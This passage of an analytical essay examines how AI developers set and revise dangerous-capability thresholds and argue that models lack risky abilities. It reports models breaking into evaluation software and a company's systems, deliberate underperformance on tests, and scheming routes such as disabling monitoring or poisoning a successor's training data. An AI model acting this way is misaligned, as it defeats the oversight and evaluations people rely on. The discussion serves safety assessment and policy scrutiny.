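The developer can no longer argue from inability for that capability and has to show that its safeguards work. OpenAI reports, for example, that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times against Astra would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, which is why OpenAI adds filters, monitoring and limits on who can use the most advanced functions.

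The developer also loses some protection against theft. If a model is incapable of serious harm, a stolen copy is too, at least until somebody improves it. Filters and monitoring on the developer's servers don't apply to a stolen copy, so OpenAI has started to encrypt saved versions of Astra and restrict access to them.

The inability argument still applies to other capabilities and to higher levels of the same one. Astra is Critical in cyber, High but not Critical in biology, and below High in AI self-improvement. These remaining inability claims determine how strong the safeguards must be, since protections designed for the High level in biology are adequate only if the model is below Critical. OpenAI defines no cyber level above Critical, so it can't use a higher threshold to limit what its cyber safeguards have to withstand.

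A developer that claims its model falls below a higher threshold needs to have defined that threshold. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for Level 4 protections for Claude Opus 4, although its policy at the time didn't publicly define that level. Anthropic replied that the critic was relying on an outdated version of the policy and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. Even so, outsiders can't check whether a model falls below a threshold if they don't have its definition.

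Crossing one threshold can also weaken the evidence about the others. Evaluators run their tests inside software that is supposed to contain the model and record its results accurately. In an internal test with 22 targets modelled on the kinds of software OpenAI uses for this purpose, Astra broke into ten, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. OpenAI says its security also relies on further layers around these components. But a developer who cites a low biology score from a model that can break into such software has to show that the model could not have tampered with the test.

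## How are thresholds set for automated AI research and loss of control?

A biological or cyber threat model specifies an attacker, a means and a target, so analysts can at least try to estimate how much harm an AI system would add. A system that speeds up its own developer's research harms nobody directly, but it may bring forward every other dangerous capability, including some nobody has thought to test. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress compressed into months.

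Anterola and colleagues base their threshold for automated AI research on how fast AI is improving, rather than on their expected-harm formula. They see this research as something that could worsen other risks, such as loss of control or the concentration of power.

Loss of control has a similar gap because the AI system is itself the attacker, and nobody can say in advance what goals it would pursue or which target it would choose. Developers therefore ask whether the system has the abilities that any such attack would need, rather than estimating harm.

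### How much automation is too much?

The three companies describe the AI research threshold partly by what AI can do in place of researchers and partly by how much it speeds up progress. The table uses version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025.

| Company | Work that AI can do | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Twice the rate expected without AI's help, plausibly because of automation |
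| OpenAI, "High" | Help as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | None |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Outperform human research scientists | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at comparable cost | Substantially faster than the historical rate |

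Anthropic's and OpenAI's upper thresholds each have two descriptions, and meeting either one is enough to cross the threshold. A company that tripled its rate of progress would cross Anthropic's threshold for speed but not OpenAI's. No company explains its choice of figure by linking it to an amount of harm.

From March 2025, Anthropic's policy had separate levels for the ability to automate entry-level AI research, which served as an earlier warning, and the ability to accelerate progress dramatically. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Version 3.1 of the policy has only the higher level, although Anthropic says in it that it may be sensible to add earlier or more measurable thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

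Version 3.0, published later that February, defined dramatic acceleration as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant the progress of capabilities.

In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, which together count as a ninefold increase. Two years of progress in one would therefore be an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress but computing power grew as before, the year would bring a 27-fold increase (3 × 3 × 3), which is only one and a half years of normal progress.

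The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while an outside review estimated that the company's rate of progress had about doubled. The self-reports may be exaggerated, but a threshold of doubled productivity would have been reached much sooner than one of doubled progress.

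### Testing whether progress has sped up

Anterola and colleagues propose measuring AI progress, fitting a baseline trend to past measurements, and testing whether a new model breaks the trend. They say the resulting threshold already covers the wording of all three companies.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides numbers for an example. It reports what METR staff found while working at the company for eleven weeks.

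1. **Measure progress.** METR used an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. It included internal models that the company had not released.
2. **Fit a baseline.** METR took the growth of Anthropic's scores between March 2024 and October 2025 as the normal rate.
3. **Test for a break.** It compared growth since October 2025 with that rate.

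The figures in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) show that the result depends on how one makes the comparison.

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

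The main interval excludes 1, so progress very probably sped up, but it includes 2, so we can't tell from the data whether Anthropic crossed its threshold. The figure is lower when all developers' models are included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

The procedure detects a change in speed but not its cause, and Anthropic's threshold requires that automation plausibly be a substantial part of the cause. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from the company's use of its own AI, which satisfies this requirement. But Anthropic's wording refers to the rate without significant AI contributions. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI,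 progress without AI would still have risen to about 1.18 times the old rate, and AI would have made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (1.9 ÷ 1.18). By this rough calculation, the company was further from the threshold than the 1.9 suggests. The true effect is larger than 1.6, though, because AI already helped with research during the baseline period.

Outsiders can't resolve the question because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a response carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details could show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

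### Can a trigger that fires late support an inability claim?

A developer making an inability argument has to say what a system can't do before relying on it, but a rate of progress can be observed only after people have used the system for research and later models have benefited from that research.

It is easy to underestimate how long faster progress takes to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index normally rises by 12 points a year and individual models score up to four points above or below the trend. If the rate of progress doubles, the index gains an extra point each month, so typical new models don't rise above the normal scatter for four months. By then the developer has made eight months' worth of progress at the old rate, with whatever safeguards it had at the start.

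Observed progress can support a narrower claim. If a company has used a model intensively for six months and its research has not sped up, the model in its current form probably can't greatly accelerate that company's research. This evidence helps the company decide whether to release the model later, but by then it has already taken the risk of using it internally. It is also weak evidence of what a competitor or thief could do with more computing power or better tools around the model.

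Anthropic's threshold partly avoids the delay because it applies if the company observes "or expect[s]" a doubling. The company used that provision in November 2026, after a long period near the threshold. In August it had said publicly that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unpublished version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company exceeded two overall. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

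METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold concerns the speed of AI progress, which doesn't by itself determine how much harm follows. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that the threshold seemed "already" crossed, based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

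*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told the US financial regulator it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had said in a system card that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the statement to the regulator concerns where the company's research is going.

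Acting on a forecast is better for this kind of threshold because it gives developers time to prepare. But a forecast that progress won't double is weak support for an inability claim. Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A developer relying on such a forecast would have claimed inability with a wide margin and been wrong within the year.

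The alternative is to test research skills directly, before the model has had time to affect progress. However, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary on the report, notes that the company's best task-based tests of AI research had reached their ceiling. Earlier that year, in February, Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim.

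### Task length as a warning sign

In August 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5 against three threat models covering automated research and loss of control: AI that speeds up researchers more than tenfold, AI that copies itself and evades shutdown, and AI that misleads evaluators or sabotages later development. All three would require long stretches of independent work, so METR measured the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimated this at a little over two hours and judged that GPT-5 fell well short of what the threat models required.

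A short time horizon is good evidence of inability only if the model was trying. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about anything that could have made the results misleading. METR designed the evaluation to cover near-future models as well, which gives developers a margin for progress between evaluations.

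The method depends on having tasks long enough that the model fails them. By May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks, and it did not regard its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, evaluators learn only that its time horizon is at least that long, so they can no longer say that it is below a higher threshold. Longer tasks would help, but a task that takes an expert two weeks is expensive to build, and evaluators need skilled people to attempt it to find out how long it takes.

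METR has since examined how companies use their models as well as what the models can do. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of misalignment risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Assessing internal use makes sense for loss of control, because a model with access to a company's own research systems could do damage there before the company releases it.

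### Inability to scheme, and inability to do harm by scheming

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) explains how a developer could argue that a system won't cause a catastrophe by scheming, which the paper defines as pursuing unintended aims covertly and strategically. A scheming system could cause harm by, for example, poisoning a successor's training data, switching off its own monitoring, or producing subtly flawed safety research.

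One can draw the argument as a graph of capabilities, in which each ability depends on those before it. To scheme, a system needs situational awareness and the ability to reason strategically about its position. To do harm by scheming, it also needs the skills for some damaging act, such as sabotaging code without anyone noticing. A developer can therefore make either of two claims:

- **Scheming inability:** the system lacks the awareness or reasoning that scheming requires.
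- **Harm inability:** the system could not cause an unacceptable outcome even if it schemed and nobody tried to stop it.

Balesni and colleagues connect the claims by splitting the probability of harm into three factors:

P(harm) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it schemes)

Scheming inability lowers the first factor and harm inability lowers the third. The middle factor concerns the system's aims, and Balesni and colleagues think the science is too immature for a safety case to rest mainly on claims about those aims. A cautious developer would therefore set the middle factor to one. In an invented example, if the developer puts the chance that the system can scheme at 10% and the chance of harm in that event at 5%, the total is 0.5%. That is far too high for a catastrophe, so the evidence for each claim has to be very strong. Balesni and colleagues use the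 formula to organise the reasoning and expect any actual numbers to be badly calibrated.

The third factor is also harder to estimate than it looks, because it applies to a system that can scheme, and such a system might deliberately fail tests of harmful skills. A developer who can't show scheming inability therefore needs a way to get scores that reflect the system's real abilities before claiming harm inability.

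In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind evaluated frontier models for the prerequisites for scheming, using five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. They found no concerning level of either, but inferring from this that the models are safe assumes, without proof, that every route to harm requires both abilities. The result is also old, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that he expected "further increases" in models' awareness that they are being evaluated or trained, which is one form of situational awareness.

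Harm inability may last longer in some settings because it depends on what access the system has. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) reviews Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. It quotes the company's claim that the models did not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". Anthropic extended its argument to future models within a stated scope.

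Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes sabotage uses the same idea. It covers AI systems that are used heavily, have extensive access, and have a "moderate capacity" for independent action and subterfuge, so that sabotage with lasting consequences becomes plausible. Anthropic expects the first safety cases above this threshold to rely heavily on the limits of what the system can do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic would add monitoring, access restrictions and evidence about the system's aims.

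### A common limit on general capability

Tests of stealth or research skill still require somebody to name the dangerous ability in advance. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on a measure of general capability instead. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the idea in his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November. Eight days later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a proposal for the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*.

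Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen, and a lower value means better predictions. Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity for several models on OpenAI's internal code. The middle column converts his figures, assumed to be natural logarithms, into the probability that a model typically assigns to the correct next token.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with this level |
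|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, which he can't name |

Pachocki argues that surprising abilities come mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict a very large body of text. He thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of improvements to pretraining as early as 2027, and that progress in monitoring would probably not keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't pass until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A suitable milestone for passing it might be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

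OpenAI's proposal adds that the limits could move as confidence in safety techniques grows and as human capabilities increase. It bases the first condition on monitoring because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

Such a limit is attractive for an inability argument because it doesn't depend on a complete list of dangers. A developer could argue that its model is unlikely to have a wholly new kind of ability because it predicts text no better than models that have already been deployed.

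But the inference has a serious gap, because developers can add abilities after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same in OpenAI's data, although almost three years of progress separate them. A limit on perplexity alone would have treated the two models as nearly equal. Mowshowitz supports publishing the figures but says that the measure misses "at least half the picture".

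The figures also provide little basis for setting the limit. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki concedes this about past levels, and his expectation for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation. A limit just above that range would be a sensible point to pause and investigate, but nobody has derived it from an amount of harm. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

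Comparing models from different companies would be harder still, because companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data. Measuring predictions per character instead of per token would remove the difference in tokens. The companies would also need a shared set of private texts. Otherwise, a company could stay within the limit by choosing texts that its model predicts badly.

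Cotra welcomed the publication and called perplexity a natural basis for limits in many possible schemes for pacing AI development. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders can't verify the published values because they come from OpenAI's private code. It also reports that the proposal doesn't specify how to enforce the limits.

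## Should a threshold move when other models, defences or competitors change?

OpenAI expects its proposed limit on general capability to move as safety techniques improve. Developers also change their thresholds for particular capabilities, or keep the thresholds and change the safeguards a model needs after crossing one. They may make either change because other models already give the same help, because defenders have become stronger, or because competitors have released similar systems without safeguards. They may also do so after learning from experience that a threshold doesn't work as they intended.

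### When another model already gives the same help

If anyone can already download a model that guides novices through making a pathogen, a second company prevents few attacks by withholding a model that gives the same help, and it denies its customers whatever good the model would do. This is the case for judging a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available.

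The argument works only if the existing model helps the same attackers as much, is as easy to get and is likely to remain available. Published weights meet the last condition because nobody can recall them. A model on a company's servers may not, since the company could withdraw it or add a filter. A developer also needs evidence that the two models help attackers equally, for example from a trial like Reflection AI's, in which the comparison group used a rival model.

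Even when these conditions hold, each release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly probability of a large attack is 0.1% without AI, and that each new model raises it by a fifth. Suppose also that companies may release any model that raises the probability by no more than a quarter from its level with existing models.

| Release | Yearly probability afterwards | Added by this release (percentage points) | Multiple of the level without AI |
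|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100% | | 1.0 |
| First | 0.120% | 0.020 | 1.2 |
| Second | 0.144% | 0.024 | 1.4 |
| Third | 0.173% | 0.029 | 1.7 |
| Fourth | 0.207% | 0.035 | 2.1 |
| Fifth | 0.249% | 0.041 | 2.5 |
| Sixth | 0.299% | 0.050 | 3.0 |

Every release passes, but together they triple the risk, and four more would bring it to about six times the original level. A rule capping total risk at twice the level without AI would have stopped the fourth release. If several companies make these releases in turn, each can truthfully say it added little risk.

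Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as taking account of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". One company may be unable to avoid the risks from a competitor's model even though the industry as a whole could avoid them. When OpenAI reviews the baseline risk from other deployments, it counts only other companies' models, so it can't cite its own previous model. It can still cite a rival's model that has caught up with that one.

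### Fixed baselines and moving ones

A fixed baseline lets developers measure the total increase in help from AI. OpenAI compares the biological help its models give with what was possible using the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with having no generative AI. For its higher biological and chemical threshold, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023". The choice between these baselines may matter little in biology, since RAND found no significant uplift from models of summer 2023 when teams planned attacks.

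A fixed baseline becomes harder to test as people without access to AI become harder to find. It also doesn't show whether withholding a particular model would prevent any harm. Developers can deal with this by using a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and a moving one to help decide what to do about it.

Anthropic has come close to this arrangement since version 3.0 of its policy. It must acknowledge significant absolute risk in its Risk Reports, even if its own contribution is small. If it considers industry-wide risk high and cites marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also explain how it compares with competitors, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision.

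An inability argument should not rely on marginal risk. A model that can help a novice obtain a pathogen can still do so after a rival's model gains the same ability. A developer who appeals to marginal risk concedes that the model has the capability and argues instead that releasing the model makes little difference. That claim needs separate evidence about the other models.

### When the same skill helps defenders

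A model that finds software flaws helps attackers break in, but it also helps defenders repair the flaws first. OpenAI says its concern at the High cyber level is that automation may upset the current balance between attackers and defenders. Buhl and colleagues consider it an open question how a safety case should account for defensive uses.

A threshold based on capability alone can't determine the risk, because a model has the same capability whoever uses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used software. Attackers need five days to exploit a flaw, and defenders need 30 days to repair it. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can use each flaw for 25 days. If defenders get it 60 days earlier and repair 900 of the flaws, attackers find only 100, even though the model's test score is the same.

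The effect also varies between defenders. A large software company may fix its products within days, while a hospital with old equipment may never install the fix. In biology, a model could help design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. Anterola and colleagues' estimate of extra harm from cybercrime more than halved when they assumed strong AI-assisted defence. They had no measurements to support that assumption, so a developer could get a very different estimate by assuming weaker defence.

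One proposal is to keep the threshold fixed and give access in stages. OpenAI lists "trust-based access", the claim that the people who get the model will not use it for severe harm, among the claims that can support a release. In 2024, Anthropic described a plan to relax some safeguards for partners after checking their trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use. Staged access can give defenders the head start in the example, but that head start ends early if an impostor passes the checks or a rival publishes an equally capable model.

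Another proposal is to count benefits separately. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic first assesses the remaining risk from each threat model, then explains whether the benefits justify the risks. This keeps a promising medical use from making a dangerous capability look harmless. But defensive use can't be counted only as a benefit, because repairing a flaw also reduces the harm that the threshold is about.

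A reasonable rule would be to include a defensive effect in the risk estimate only when there is evidence that it has happened, such as records of installed repairs. If a developer raises a threshold because of a particular defence, it should say so and lower the threshold again if the defence lapses. For example, a developer that raises a biological threshold because companies check orders for synthetic DNA should lower it if those checks stop.

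### What companies may do when competitors take fewer precautions

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It must first judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and share information to support that claim. The clause changes the response to a threshold, not the threshold.

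These conditions prevent a company from matching its least careful competitor, but not from being only slightly more careful. Suppose one company blocks 99% of harmful requests and a rival with an equally capable model blocks 50%. The first company could argue that blocking only 60% would add little risk, because attackers would choose the rival anyway. If the rival later improved its safeguards, attackers would have a reason to switch to the first company's model. The clause would be safer if it expired when the competitor's safeguards improved, but OpenAI doesn't say that it would expire then.

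Williams and Freund show that Anthropic's provisions about competitors have become broader. Under the first version, in 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer seemed likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Under the second, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said that in this case it would also press the US government to regulate.

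Before version 3.0, Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic started from strong protections for future models and could weaken them if competitors had none. It now starts from weaker protections and commits to stronger ones only in certain situations. If Anthropic has or will imminently have a model that can dramatically accelerate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make this argument, it must match their overall risk reduction.

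Determining whether either situation applies requires good information about other companies' unreleased models or safeguards, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough. As a result, uncertainty about competitors now usually leaves the weaker protections in place, whereas it used to leave the stronger ones.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Until version 3.0, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. It dropped this commitment in February 2026.

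First, the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than Anthropic had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk. But the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials didn't resolve the doubt, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trials ended. The company applied safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

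The second reason was that governments had moved slowly. The third was that one company might be unable to provide the later safeguards. As an example, Anthropic cites RAND's highest security standard, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber organisations. RAND calls this standard "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have made compliance easy by defining the later safeguards weakly, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

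Ambiguity alone is a poor reason to promise less. If a developer can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it could improve the tests, widen the safety margin or treat the model as dangerous, as Anthropic did in biology. Ambiguity matters to Anthropic's argument because the company had hoped a clear crossing would lead others to adopt the same protections. Without a clear crossing, it expected to bear the burden alone, and it argues that a pause by one careful company could leave less careful ones in the lead.

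The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund accept this concern and think the competitive problem is real. They would rather Anthropic say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would abandon under pressure, and they note that Anthropic didn't lower any existing protections.

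Williams and Freund also object to Anthropic dropping its pause commitment. They argue that without it, the company is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risk, and that a risk acknowledged in a report would attract less attention than a pause. Some people lost trust because the company had let them believe the commitment was binding. Other developers may cite the change as a reason to weaken their own policies without adding new forms of transparency. Williams and Freund also argue that a company that considers collective action essential should campaign harder for regulation.

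### Do thresholds loosen as models reach them?

Critics suspect that developers relax thresholds when their models get close to them. Anthropic's policy changelogs are the most detailed public record of such changes. The table covers several of these changes, using Anthropic's reasons and Williams and Freund's comparison.

| Date | Change | Direction | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to copy itself and adapt now triggers more testing instead of stricter safeguards; new threshold for AI research | Mixed | The original level of self-copying didn't need stricter safeguards |
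| October 2024 | No fixed sixfold buffer between tested models and a threshold | Looser | Nobody could confidently predict the right buffer |
| March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed | Capabilities don't fall naturally into levels |
| May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | Theft by a few employees has little effect on the relevant risks |
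| February 2026 | No threshold for automating entry-level AI research; new threshold for sabotage | Mixed | Part of the general rewrite |
| July 2026 | AI progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed significantly | Looser | The threshold should capture acceleration that feeds on itself |

The timing supports the critics to some extent. Anthropic narrowed the Level 3 security standard in the same month it first applied Level 3 protections. It removed the threshold for entry-level research two weeks after saying that it was increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had crossed it. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models. However, Anthropic had already begun to publish reports explaining this voluntarily for its strongest models,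 including Claude Opus 4.6.

Since the July change, Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed if AI progress would have slowed to half its normal rate but AI tools restored it to normal. The tools would have doubled progress compared with what would have happened without them, but progress wouldn't be accelerating. This reasoning is coherent, though the change came shortly before the August report in which Anthropic put its acceleration just below a factor of two.

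Timing can't prove the charge, because developers learn most about a threshold when a model gets near it. Nobody had to decide exactly what "double the rate of progress" meant while AI contributed little to research. Anthropic concedes in its July changelog that this threshold has been difficult to make measurable.

OpenAI's case also tests this charge. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, much of which dated from 2023, as models approached or crossed thresholds. One of its unreleased models had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it was applying tougher safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring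 at about 20%.

OpenAI had announced in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and it still designated Astra Critical two weeks after confirming the rewrite. Both facts are evidence that it wasn't trying to avoid the label. But a rewrite could still loosen the policy, even if it added expensive monitoring. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and a rewrite could replace this halt with an easier condition.

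### How an outsider could tell evidence from pressure

A developer revises a threshold on new evidence when it has learned something about the harm or the tests. For example, novices with AI did much worse in the laboratory trial than forecasters expected, which could justify a higher cut-off on a written virology test. A developer revises under pressure when the threshold has become too hard to keep because safeguards aren't ready or customers might leave for a rival.

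Competitive pressure can be a legitimate reason to move a threshold. If pausing would let a reckless competitor take the lead, continuing might reduce the overall risk. But this is a claim about competitors, and the developer should defend it as one instead of presenting it as a discovery about what the model can do. Anthropic openly gives both kinds of reason for its rewrite.

To judge a revision, an outsider would need several records:

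- **Results under both wordings.** The developer would say which of its current models cross the old threshold and which cross the new one.
- **Unreleased models.** It would record what it knew about models in training when it made the change, if necessary by giving confidential results to an independent reviewer.
- **Conditions set in advance.** It would state which findings would raise the threshold and which would lower it, before it had the findings.
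- **Total risk.** It would estimate the risk before and after the change against the same fixed baseline, so that a series of small revisions couldn't hide a large one.
- **Internal objections.** It would keep the advice of staff who disagreed and show it to the reviewer.

Anthropic already links marked-up comparisons for its smaller revisions in 2026, but lists none for version 3.0. When it dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, it disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's ability, and that the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the buffer. Readers can therefore see both Anthropic's scientific reason for removing the requirement and its difficulty in meeting it.

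The changelog doesn't include results under both the old and new wordings, which would be especially useful for the July 2026 revision. If Anthropic's models were also below the AI research threshold under the old wording, the revision didn't change their status at the time and was probably a clarification. If they had already crossed the old threshold, the revision reversed that result, and the company would need much stronger evidence to justify the change.

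## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable, and what can the public contribute?

Good records would let an outsider check a developer's reasons for moving a threshold, but they would not show that the developer should decide how much risk other people bear.

Setting a threshold requires a factual judgment about what would happen if people had a system with a given capability, and a value judgment about how much of the resulting harm is tolerable. In a hypothetical case, experts agree that a model would raise the yearly probability of an epidemic killing 100,000 people from 0.3% to 0.4% and bring a useful vaccine forward by two years. Two people could accept these estimates and still disagree about whether to release the model. Another laboratory trial might change the estimates but couldn't settle their disagreement.

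Koessler and colleagues divide the value question into three trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and whether it is worse to allow something dangerous or to block something harmless. Fairness also affects how much risk is acceptable. US oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter risk limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, even though a death there adds no more to the total number of deaths than one elsewhere.

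### How other industries chose their limits

The UK nuclear industry has two limits for a member of the public's risk of death. A risk above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The principle comes from a 1974 law on health and safety at work. Critics call it vague and say it can make companies too cautious.

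The UK's Health and Safety Executive looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving to decide how much risk was tolerable. It published its reasoning for discussion in 1988, as a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell had recommended, and revised it in 1992.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted the public on its safety goals for nuclear power. It also compared the risks of nuclear power with others, including those of coal, its main competitor for generating electricity. Under the goals, a nearby resident's risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents, which gives a limit of about one in two million a year. A second goal applies the same 0.1% to deaths from cancer. In the 1983 version, the individual limit covered people within one mile of a plant, and the limit for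 the wider population covered those within 50 miles.

Koessler and colleagues find that most regulators seem to have reviewed and copied limits from other industries or countries, which may explain why so many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. Maritime regulators are an exception. They worked out how much benefit society should get for each death risked, using aviation as the model because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They measured the benefit by company revenue.

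Limits on large accidents vary much more. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the UK limits for transporting dangerous substances are one in 10,000 a year (unacceptable) and one in a million (acceptable). The Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are 100,000 times stricter, at one in a billion and one in 100 billion. The activities differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but an AI developer could find an existing limit to support almost any decision.

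### What carries over to AI

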